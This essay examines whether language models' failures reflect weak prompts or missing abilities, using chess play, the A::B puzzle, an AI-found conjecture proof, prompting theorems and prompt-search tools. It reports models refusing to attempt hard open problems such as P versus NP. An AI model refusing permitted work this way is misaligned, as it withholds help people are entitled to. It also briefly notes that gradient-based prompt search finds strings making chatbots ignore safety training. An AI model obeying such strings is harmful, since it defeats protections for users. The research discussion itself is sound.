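In 2023 Grant Slatton tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, hoping for an Elo rating of about 1000, the level of a casual player. He described the board position, gave long instructions and had the model write out a chain of thought, but the bot lost badly to a chess engine set to look only one move ahead. He reported that GPT-4 cannot play chess.

Slatton (2023) took this back on 18 September. A new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was playing at about 1800 Elo. A player with that rating should score about 99% against one rated 1000. The model beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level rated around 1700 and lost respectably at the next level, around 2000. Another user had it play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and reported that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal.

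But Slatton had changed both the model and the prompt. The new model simply continued a text, whereas GPT-4 had gone through the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and Slatton blamed that training for the earlier failure. He had also dropped the descriptions and instructions, and gave the new model a bare record of a game in the format that chess databases use. A made-up example looks like this:

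```
[White "Polgar"]
[Black "Anand"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

The most likely continuation of such a text is Black's next move. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini used the same format and added very high ratings for both players. He thought the ratings made little difference but did not test this.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post from the same year, offers a better comparison because it kept the model the same. In a "magic prompt", the author told ChatGPT-3.5 that it was a grandmaster and should reply with only a move. The author also pasted in the record of all the moves so far with every turn. In four games with this prompt, ChatGPT won twice, once against Stockfish's weakest level and once against the author, who had deliberately played a bizarre opening. The other two games ended when it insisted on an illegal move, on move 20 in one and on move 33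 in the other, where it was far ahead but tried to capture its own queen. In two games played as an ordinary conversation, it could no longer produce a legal move by moves 8 and 14.

Six games is a small sample, but these were all the games the author had played with that model, and the gap is large. Repeating the full list of moves added no new information, since every move was already in the conversation. The author guesses that a complete list looks more like the chess in the model's training data than a chat with moves scattered through it does. The prompt also assigned a role and banned commentary, and nobody tested these parts separately.

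One reader of the post was 85% confident that no change to the prompt would stop the illegal moves, reasoning that ChatGPT couldn't keep track of the board. Giving it the position directly may not help. When another reader had GPT-3.5 keep track of the position in standard notation, it made its first illegal move on move 7, so Slatton's careful board descriptions may have been part of his problem. The post's author later added a note that the post understated ChatGPT, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays legal moves consistently with the right prompt. That is a different model, though, and the first reader's prediction about the original one may well have been correct. Claude and Llama 2 13B could not play a legal game with or without the magic prompt.

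A year later most models still played terribly, as a blogger called Dynomight found by testing them. Dynomight then got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, picks out the two changes that helped most. One was to include three examples of a game so far and a legal next move. The other was to have GPT-4o repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own. (Dynomight also fine-tuned the model on chess, but Willison found the results from prompting more convincing.)

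The prompt made a big difference to chat models, but it doesn't fully explain Slatton's reversal. With the magic prompt, ChatGPT-3.5 reached a rating of only about 1000. A strong amateur who commented on the post said that GPT-4 and the other models still couldn't play competitively against him when given prompts much like those that worked for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. So some of the gain came from the new model. Training data may explain why other companies' models lacked chess ability that a prompt could bring out. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher.

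In these cases the prompt revealed the ability, because three sample moves can't teach chess and a list of moves that the model has to copy contains no advice. It's less clear what the ability was. The same amateur often lost to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in normal play, but beat it comfortably by choosing an odd opening and keeping the position closed. When White marched the king up the board from move 2, the model did the same with its own king and was checkmated on move 9. It was continuing the kind of game it was given, even when that meant playing silly moves. Its rating of 1800 describes how it played against opponents who played sensibly.

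Current models still make illegal moves. In July 2026 the best language model on a public chess leaderboard forfeited up to 8.5% of its games for illegal moves, and weaker frontier models forfeited up to about a third. These figures depend on the leaderboard's prompt, so they are open to the same doubt as Slatton's first report.

### The A::B puzzle

In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin posted a small puzzle that he said GPTs would never solve. He called it a great proof that GPTs can't reason outside their training data, and added that spending trillions of dollars on a bigger one wouldn't help. The prediction-market page *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* reproduces his post.

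The puzzle, as set out by Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, uses four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the player must rewrite them by one of four rules:

| Neighbours | Become |
|---|---|
| A# #A | nothing |
| B# #B | nothing |
| A# #B | #B A# |
| B# #A | #A B# |

Facing symbols with the same letter vanish, and those with different letters change places. Taelin's example, B# A# #B #A B#, takes three steps:

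```
B# A# #B #A B#     A# and #B change places
B# #B A# #A B#     B# and #B vanish
A# #A B#           A# and #A vanish
B#
```

The player can rewrite the pairs in any order. Each symbol has its # on only one side, so it can belong to only one facing pair at a time, and rewriting one pair never disrupts another. A problem takes the most steps when every symbol facing right has to pass every symbol facing left. With $n$ symbols, half facing each way, that takes $(n/2)^2$ steps, which is 36 for 12 symbols and 100 for 20. Each step is easy, but a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong.

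After readers objected to Taelin's claim, his *A::B Prompting Challenge* offered \$10,000 for a prompt that got a model to solve at least 45 of 50 random 12-symbol problems. The prompt could contain anything, up to 8,000 tokens, and the model had 32,000 tokens for its answer. Entrants could choose any public transformer-based model, but they couldn't train it on the problem or let it run code.

Taelin's original post used a problem with only seven symbols, and people accused him of moving the goalposts when he raised the number to 12. He conceded that his first statement was "absolutely wrong", because GPTs can obviously solve seven-symbol problems. There are only $4^7$ of these, about 16,000, and he pointed out that a prompt could simply list the solutions (though not within his own limit of 8,000 tokens). With 12 symbols there are almost 17 million. Some increase was fair, since a test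 that a lookup table can pass is weak evidence of reasoning. But he also limited in advance what a defeat would mean. He wrote that a winning prompt wouldn't show that GPTs can solve the puzzle in general, and that none would ever manage 20 symbols without running code.

Taelin announced that an entrant called Bob had beaten the challenge, and offered another \$2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least 10 of 12 problems. That prize went to choltha, whose prompt for Claude 3 Opus explained how to go through the string pair by pair and gave a worked example. Running it on the 12 problems cost \$2.76. Another prompt, saved in Taelin's account, urges the model to "surpass your limits right here right now", then presents the rules as a computer function for it to simulate.

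One losing entry got 8 of 12, and three of its four misses happened because the model reached its limit of 4,096 tokens before it finished. Someone who counted only right answers would have mistaken these for reasoning errors. choltha couldn't get Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, up to 10 out of 12, no matter how he changed the prompt.

### Did the prompt teach the model to solve it?

Taelin's critics could say that the models had been able to solve the puzzle all along. Taelin could reply that a person had worked out a method and the model had merely followed it. Anwar and colleagues left the same question open for the model that learned to multiply from a long explanation in its prompt.

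Whether a successful prompt refutes a claim of inability depends on which part of the task the claim was about. Taelin had made at least two claims. One was that GPTs can't carry out long manipulations of symbols. The winning prompts are good evidence against this, at least for 12 symbols, because the model had to apply the method it was given dozens of times without a slip. His other claim was that GPTs can't reason their way through something new. The prompts are little evidence against this, because the entrants themselves had worked out how the model should scan the string and keep track of its changes.

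A tester can check whether a prompt contains the answers by comparing its length with the number of problems it solves. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026), a theoretical study of prompts made of ordinary text, concludes that if a very long prompt gets a model to solve a mathematical problem, somebody has probably put the information in the answer into the prompt. A prompt that solved many problems this way would have to hold the information for all their different answers. Nearly 17 million answers won't fit into 8,000 tokens, so the entrants can't have done that. But a short prompt can hold a method that determines every answer, so this check can't rule out that the prompt supplied the method.

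Another check is to try the prompt on a weaker model. If the prompt contained the whole solution, any model that can copy would succeed with it. Sonnet's failure suggests that the task also required enough accuracy to get through a long series of steps, which Opus had and Sonnet lacked.

By these standards, the prompts in the first two episodes supplied very little. Cammarata's cue gave GPT-3 a way to object, and the game record put chess into a familiar form. General encouragement such as "Let's think step by step" supplies even less, since it is the same for every problem. According to *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, short prompts of this kind can effectively influence only the first part of the output, and a prompt for a long proof would need to include the proof's core techniques. For the A::B puzzle, the fairest test of Taelin's second claim would be to give a model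 only the four rules and let it devise its own way of keeping track.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

Taelin also wrote that GPTs would never manage the long reasoning that hard mathematical theorems require. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra divides its work among several copies of the model, called agents.

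The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A cycle is a loop that runs along edges and returns to its start without repeating a vertex. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split part of the graph in two. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. On a cube, for instance, the outlines of the six faces form such a list, because each edge borders two faces.

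OpenAI's *A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long. A known result lets it consider only graphs in which three edges meet at every vertex. An older theorem gives each edge a label of three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels at every vertex add up to 000 without carrying (1 + 1 = 0). The proof then replaces each label with two three-digit strings whose sum is that label. For example, if the labels at a vertex are 001, 010 and 011, the edges can get the pairs {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}. Each string used there is on exactly two of the edges. If this holds at every vertex, the edges carrying a given string form cycles, and each edge is in two cycles because it carries two strings.

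The difficulty is that the vertices at the two ends of an edge may require different pairs. The proof expresses the condition that they agree as a system of linear equations, which has a solution unless a certain sum equals 1. This sum counts each edge it includes once from each end, so it is even and equals 0. Geelen's *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) and *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) soon restated the argument in forms that other mathematicians may find easier to read.

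The proof overturned an expectation that the model would fail, whereas the other episodes overturned test results. Nobody had reported that this model failed at the problem. Earlier models' answers seem to have reflected the same expectation. In a forum thread about the proof, where mNovak and others discussed the prompt, one reader said they had asked GPT-5.5 how likely GPT-5.6 was to solve the problem in three pages, and it answered that the chance was close to zero. Another reader said that models had refused to attempt the P versus NP question because it was too hard.

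The prompt OpenAI released, *Prompt used for "A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*, begins with exact definitions that cover even a graph with no edges. It then tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists. This rules out replying that the problem is open, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* calls the model's most likely honest answer. It also directs the model to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. OpenAI couldn't have known that the conjecture was true, and if it had been false, the same instruction would have sent every agent looking for a proof that didn't exist.

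Much of the rest concerns how to organize the search. The model may run up to 64 agents at once, which should start from substantially different approaches. It shouldn't tell most of them which approach currently looks best, so that they don't all settle on the same attractive but incomplete idea. If an approach gets stuck on a step as hard as the conjecture itself, the model should mark it as blocked until there is a new idea. Other agents must try to refute every candidate proof, using a list of typical mistakes such as a reduction that creates a new bridge. One reader in the forum thread guessed that this level of detail came from false proofs in earlier attempts.

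The prompt also rules out stopping at partial results or an explanation of why the problem is hard. The model may look up standard theorems on the web but not a solution to the conjecture, and it should spend at least eight hours before considering giving up, though it finished in just under one. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt is "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort".

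The model probably had a good deal of help from the literature in finding the proof, but very little from the prompt. The prompt does mention "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints", and the proof uses both, since the labels in the older theorem are what mathematicians call a flow. But these are two entries in a list of about ten broad approaches, and flows were already a standard way to attack the problem. The prompt doesn't include the step from labels to pairs or the equations. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whom The Decoder quotes, traces the core ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger and assumes that the model drew on such work.

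Bloom's explanation of why people missed the proof fits the view that the prompt helped mainly by telling the model to persist. He imagines a mathematician who expects to fail, tries the natural labelling, and gives up when the algebra doesn't work, while an AI keeps trying small variations. Testing this view would require running the same model several times on the bare statement of the conjecture, with the same computing power, and counting how often it succeeded. Neither the proof nor the prompt document reports such a run, and none seems to be public.

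Keeping the number of agents the same would be especially important. According to a Scientific American report on another proof, Sol Ultra runs four agents in parallel by default, and the prompt allowed 16 times as many. If a plain prompt with four agents failed, the reason might be the wording or the smaller amount of computing.

Other results from 2026 show that long instructions aren't always necessary. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an open problem by Paul Erdős, and it found a solution. PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést* reports that the researcher Dmitry Rybin asked GPT-5.6 Pro to disprove a nearly 30-year-old conjecture about networks, and it produced a counterexample after about five and a half hours.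 Rybin's four messages totaled 58 words, but three of them urged the model to keep looking, so this prompt also called for extra effort. Because these cases involved different problems and different versions of the model, they can't show what GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra would have done with a plain statement of the cycle double cover conjecture.

*AutoformBench* (2026) gave models 341 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, once with a textbook to consult and once without it. Anthropic's Opus used the book on 323 of the theorems. It proved 198 theorems either way, 6 only with the book, including Rouché's theorem, and 2 only without it. Those 6 are weak evidence that the book helped, because a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would happen 29% of the time even if the book made no difference. Google's Gemini proved 10 only with the book and 7 only without it.

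In the same month as the proof, OpenAI published a comparison of this kind for a set of puzzle games on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low scores to the software around the model. OpenAI's own software let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensed older material to save space. With this software, and without any cleverer wording, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

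Researchers now include the instruction to persist in ordinary testing. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested models on randomly chosen conjectures and, on the second attempt, instructed them not to stop if a problem was "labeled open" or their first approach failed. A failure is more informative under this prompt because the tester has addressed one known reason for giving up. Choosing conjectures at random also avoids Bloom's objection that AI companies try many open problems and report only the successes. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems that summer, at under \$2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that it had released neither the prompts nor the number of problems on which it had spent as much without solving them.

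## Whether a better prompt always exists and whether it can be found

People who blame a failure on the prompt assume that a better prompt exists. They often also assume that somebody could find it, but a prompt can exist without anyone having a practical way to find it.

For a single question, a better prompt nearly always exists, because a tester can write the answer into it. The claim worth testing is about one prompt used on many held-out instances. With $S(p,q)$ again standing for the chance that prompt $p$ brings a right answer to question $q$, it is easy to confuse two quantities:

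$$\max_p \mathbb{E}_q[S(p,q)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_q\left[\max_p S(p,q)\right]$$

The left score is the highest that any single prompt gets on the whole set of questions. For the right score, the tester knows the answers and can pick a new prompt for each question, so even a model that can only copy can score close to 100%.

### Steering a model to a chosen word

The best-known experiment on what prompts can make a model do measures the right-hand quantity. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treated a language model the way engineers treat a machine they want to control. They called an output reachable if some prompt of the allowed length makes the model produce it. They took 5,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, each 8 to 32 tokens long, and searched for up to ten tokens to put before each snippet that would make the model's top prediction match the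 actual next token. They succeeded more than 97% of the time with three downloadable models.

They then tested other target tokens and found that the 75 a model ranked as most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, they reached only 46% with the model Falcon-7b, though the search may have missed prompts that would reach some of the remaining 54%. Some tokens at the very bottom of the ranking became the model's top choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A token's low probability under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that no other prompt would produce it.

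None of this shows that the models could do a task. Each success was a single token, and a program that already knew the target made the prompt for that one snippet. The same program could probably find one prompt that makes a model answer "yes" to "Is 91 prime?" and another that makes it answer "no".

### Prompts as programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete, which means there is a single transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) that can compute anything a computer program can, given the right prompt. The prompt can't simply contain the answers, because it has a fixed length and must work for infinitely many inputs.

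The prompt contains a program for an imaginary machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s. The program needs only a few kinds of instruction, such as moving along a tape, writing a digit, or jumping to another instruction if the current digit is 1. The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and writes each step in its chain of thought, which it later rereads to work out what is on the tapes. The chain of thought is essential because transformers that must answer at once can't even tell whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of 1s.

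Qiu and colleagues built this transformer for the purpose rather than training it, and gave it exact arithmetic and attention that goes only to the best-matching tokens. A model trained on ordinary text may follow a program for a while, as the winning A::B entries showed, but it makes mistakes. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. So the theorem shows that the transformer design itself doesn't prevent a prompt from doing this, but it doesn't show what GPT-5 or any other trained model can do.

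Such a prompt might also supply the ability itself, rather than reveal one the model already has. A computer processor can run any chess program, but few people would say that the processor on its own can play chess.

### Counting prompts against answers

A counting argument shows that short prompts can't make a model with fixed weights do every task. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the prompt has 20. Each token carries $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so the whole prompt carries about 332. If coin tosses decide the right answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, there are $2^{1000}$ possible answer keys. A model that always gives its most likely answer produces one set of answers per prompt, so 20-token prompts can produce at most about $2^{332}$ sets, and for almost every key, none of them gets all the answers right.

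Partial success has a limit too. The number of keys that differ from a given set of answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions (for $\varepsilon$ up to a half) is no more than $2^{1000H(\varepsilon)}$, where

$$H(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

The prompts can match most of the answer keys with at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers wrong only if $332+1000H(\varepsilon)$ is roughly 1,000 or more, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.17. Even the best 20-token prompt will therefore usually get no more than about 83% of the answers right.

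Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) give the smallest case of the argument in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* If the prompt, question and answer are each one token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign answers to questions but only $V$ prompts.

In most tasks that people care about, a rule determines the answers, unlike in coin tosses. The prompt "Add the two numbers" is a few tokens long and specifies the answers to any number of sums, but only for a model that can already add. The argument does show that a short prompt can select something the model has learned but can't supply much that it hasn't. No 20-token prompt will get a model to recite a company's 1,000 private phone numbers if they weren't in its training data.

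### Prompts that are too short or too long

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that lengthening a hard prompt (one made of ordinary tokens) doesn't remove the limit on what it can make a model do, even though a longer prompt carries more information. For some sets of questions and any transformer, there is a set of answers that no hard prompt can produce, even if the prompt's length may grow as any fixed power of the answers' length. The proof uses two questions and shows that the model's outputs for them become more alike as the prompt in front of them grows, until the model can't give each question its own answer.

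The paper has separate theorems for short and long prompts. For short prompts, it proves that the prompt's influence is roughly proportional to its length divided by the number of tokens written so far, so a short prompt mainly affects the start of a long answer. When the prompt is much longer than the answer, the question's influence fades instead. In the extreme case, a prompt that makes the model give a particular answer to one question makes it give the same answer to every other question that has the same length and ends in the same token.

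These theorems are weaker than they sound. They guarantee that each model has some length at which the effect takes over, but they don't give that length for any real model. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token question after a 100,000-token prompt would get 0.05% of it, but models learn to spread attention unevenly. The theorem on short prompts is also about the average change per token, which can be tiny and still matter. For a 1,000-token answer, raising the natural log probability by an average of 0.003 per token makes the whole answer about 20 times as likely. The theorem also concerns one exact answer text, while most problems have many acceptable solutions, and a few words that start the model on a better method may be enough to reach one of them.

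The paper includes a small test on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students. The short prompt was a request for a strict, step-by-step proof. For the "hint" prompt, the researchers condensed each problem's solution to its core idea, about a tenth of the original length. The long prompt contained all 90 hints. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

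| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| One hint | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| All 90 hints | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The hints helped a great deal, but each was written for one problem and gave away much of the solution. When given all 90 hints at once, the models sometimes applied an idea meant for another problem. They still solved far more than with no prompt, so the long prompt had only partly obscured the question. The short prompt changed none of the totals, and none changed with ten attempts per problem either. That is odd if the models sampled their answers, since chance alone would usually shift a total by a problem or two.

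### Tuned vectors instead of words

A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt consists of vectors that training has tuned directly, rather than vectors converted from words. Prefix-tuning puts tuned vectors in front of the text at every layer of the network. Petrov and colleagues point out that a soft prompt can do whatever an ordinary prompt of the same length can, and that a prefix can do whatever a soft prompt can. So if no prefix of a given length can get a model to do something, no ordinary prompt of that length can either.

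A single tuned vector can produce more distinct outputs than a one-token prompt. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single tuned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, and they did not search for all of them.

But they also proved a limit. In each attention layer, a transformer takes a weighted average of information from the tokens it has read. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$; the weights for each position add up to 1. If a prefix takes a share $a_i$ of the attention, the weight on each token of the text becomes

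$$A'_{ij}=(1-a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

The prefix shrinks the attention weights on all the text's tokens by the same factor. If the model gave "salad" twice as much attention as "tomato" without the prefix, it still does with it. The prefix also adds a vector to the layer's output. If the prefix is a single vector, this addition always points in the same direction, whatever the text contains. Fine-tuning can change which tokens the model attends to.

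Petrov and colleagues tested this with tiny transformers. They trained one to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it sorted 91% of lists perfectly. After fine-tuning on descending order, it sorted 85% of lists correctly, but with a tuned prefix instead of fine-tuning, it got none right. They trained another on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without indicating which one to do, so it performed one at random. A prefix could make it do any of the four with 90 to 98% accuracy. In a deeper network trained on the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93% on a new task that combined sorting up and then adding one. It reached 1% on another new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it appears in the list. That task isn't hard for a transformer, but it requires counting, which the network had never learned.

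The explanation is less certain than the results. A prefix in one layer changes the input to the next, so it can change the attention pattern there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes considerably alter the attention of large language models but still perform badly, and concluded that fixed attention can't be the reason. The results are also hard to apply to a large model. A tiny network's skills are known exactly, but a model trained on much of the internet has so many that almost any new task might be a combination of them.

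Other theorems about tuned vectors point in opposite directions. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a single-layer transformer and just two training examples that no soft prompt can make it memorize, however long the prompt is. Changing the weights would do it. On the other side, Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer with random weights approximate any function in a broad class. The functions take a point as input and return a number, and they must not jump. The prompt stores $n$ sample points $x_i$ with their values $y_i$, and the network returns a weighted average in which nearby samples count most:

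$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

Here $h$ sets how near a sample must be to matter. Longer prompts store more samples and give better approximations. The results don't conflict, because they concern different networks and tasks. Since Hsu and Lai's network has learned nothing, all the knowledge must be in the prompt. So the existence of a working soft prompt may show nothing about the model.

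### Prompts as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as evidence, whereas the theorems so far treat it as a container for information. A model is trained on many tasks, and an ideal model would use its prompt to infer which of them it now faces. A perfect prompt lets it identify the right task with certainty.

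They tried this with small networks trained to predict coin flips, where the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After $n$ flips with $k$ heads, the ideal prediction for the next flip is

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose the tester wants the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of one head and five tails brings the ideal prediction to 25%, and one of 20 heads and 80 tails brings it to 20.6%. So a prompt of ordinary tokens can get as close as the tester likes if it is long enough. A soft prompt of only six vectors got trained networks to the best possible performance and beat every six-token hard prompt. (With only two tokens, heads and tails, there are 64 of these, so trying them all was easy.)

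Genewein and colleagues then tested a task with two equally likely coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Training covered both coins, but no prompt works perfectly for this task. Any run of flips makes the ideal predictor more confident in a single probability of heads, and no prompt can convey that the probability is one of two values and never between them. Soft prompts also failed, while some ways of adjusting the weights succeeded. The other case in which a perfect prompt may not exist is a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

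For coins, the researchers knew exactly what the training contained. They acknowledge that nobody can say as precisely what a commercial model has learned, so the theory explains why some prompts can't exist, but a tester can't use it to predict which ones. Falling short of an ideal predictor is also a much milder failure than being unable to do a task.

### The size of the search

Even where a good prompt exists, nobody can find it by trying every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that had tested a trillion per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $10^{30}$ of them.

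Cleverer methods may not need to try every prompt, but *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a transformer, a set of questions with answers, and a limit on the prompt's length, whether any prompt reaches a required level of performance. It is in the class NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed prompt. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, the proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For every formula, the proof constructs a transformer and a task for which a working prompt exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast general method for finding prompts would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The result holds even with only one question, and also when the model always takes its most likely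 token.

This worst-case result shows that some transformers, namely ones built to encode difficult formulas, are hard to search. It leaves open whether trained models are. It also implies less than it would have before October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the common assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported the computer-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Whether P equals NP is still open, so there may be no method whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. But NP-completeness no longer suggests that finding a prompt takes exponential time, even in the worst case.

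### How search programs work

Practical search methods give up on finding the best prompt and try to improve the one they have. AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name, swaps one token at a time. It starts with placeholder tokens after the question. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the probability of the right answers would change if the vector for one of those tokens moved slightly. If $g$ is the gradient at some position and $e_w$ is the vector for a candidate token $w$, then the product

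$$e_w\cdot g$$

estimates how good $w$ would be there. The program computes this for the whole vocabulary, runs the model on the few tokens that look best, keeps a swap if it really helps, and moves on to another position. The estimate saves it from running the model 100,000 times for every position.

The resulting prompts are often gibberish. One prompt for judging film reviews ended in "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which no human tester would have thought of. Bhargava and colleagues used a later method based on AutoPrompt for their longer prompts, and other researchers have used it to find strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it directly on most commercial models. It can also get stuck when improving a prompt requires two changes that would each make it worse on their own.

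Later methods use a language model to write the candidate prompts, so the prompts are readable and the search doesn't need access to the model's weights. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou et al., 2022) describes one such method, APE (automatic prompt engineer). APE gives a model several questions with their answers and has it generate many guesses at the instruction that produced them. It then scores each guess on a sample of questions and keeps the best ones. It can also have the model write variations on those.

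OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), gives its model a list of earlier instructions with their scores, ordered from worst to best, and a few sample problems. APE's model doesn't get the scores of earlier instructions. OPRO's model then writes new instructions meant to score higher, and the program tests them, adds the good ones to the list and repeats.

A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, runs the current prompt on a few tasks and saves a full record, including the reasoning, the error messages and any comments from the grader. A model reads this record, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those tasks, the program tests it on a larger validation set. Along with the prompt that has the best average, GEPA keeps those that do best on at least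 one validation task, since a prompt that is mediocre overall may contain a useful idea. It picks from this pool for the next round. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat a common form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

*p1* (2026), which reviews these methods, describes another family that trains a separate model to write prompts and rewards it when they work.

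### From "Let's think step by step" to machine-found phrases

People and programs have both found prompts that raise models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues gave the problems to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, and it solved 10.4% of them. When they started its answer with "Let's think step by step", it wrote out its reasoning and solved 40.7%. A tester who tried only the plain questions would have concluded that the model could barely do school mathematics.

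APE and OPRO then searched for better phrases. Yang and colleagues tested all the phrases on PaLM 2-L, a Google model that OPRO had also used in its search.

| Phrase before the answer | Source | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.4% | 34.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Kojima and colleagues | 40.7% | 71.8% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure…" | APE | 43.0% | 58.8% |
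| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" | OPRO | | 80.2% |

A person found most of the improvement by hand. APE added 2.3 points on the older model, which could be mostly chance on a test of 1,319 problems, and its phrase did worse than Kojima's on PaLM 2-L. OPRO's 8.4 points are a real gain, but they were measured on the same model it had used to tune the phrase. Small differences in wording still mattered. PaLM 2-L scored 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together" but 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that phrase with Kojima's.

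Developers have since trained their models to write out their reasoning without being asked, so this phrase now adds little. That may be why the short prompt did not improve results on the AIME problems, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which was trained to reason this way.

### What search adds now

Recent results often show smaller gains, but not always. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) ran 141 prompt searches on eight models solving chess puzzles. The GEPA method had the highest median gain and raised average accuracy for six of the eight models. Two other methods sometimes found nothing better than the original prompt and returned it unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it, but the weakest models stayed far behind even when they improved significantly.

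More elaborate prompting methods don't always work better. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026), seven small models had to send each query to the right subject area or reject it. Adding worked examples to the prompt worked best for four of the models, and the prompt optimizer GEPA worked best for none. The models already had the subject knowledge, and better prompts mainly helped them output the right label.

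*PRIME* (2026) is the clearest exception to the pattern of small gains. On a set of algorithmic tasks, a structured prompt raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 90.0%. Small models had the largest relative gains, but they also had the most room to improve. A prompt that lays out the reasoning may also supply part of the method, as in the A::B puzzle. Still, a tester who used only the plain prompt would have seen less than half the accuracy the models could reach with this help.

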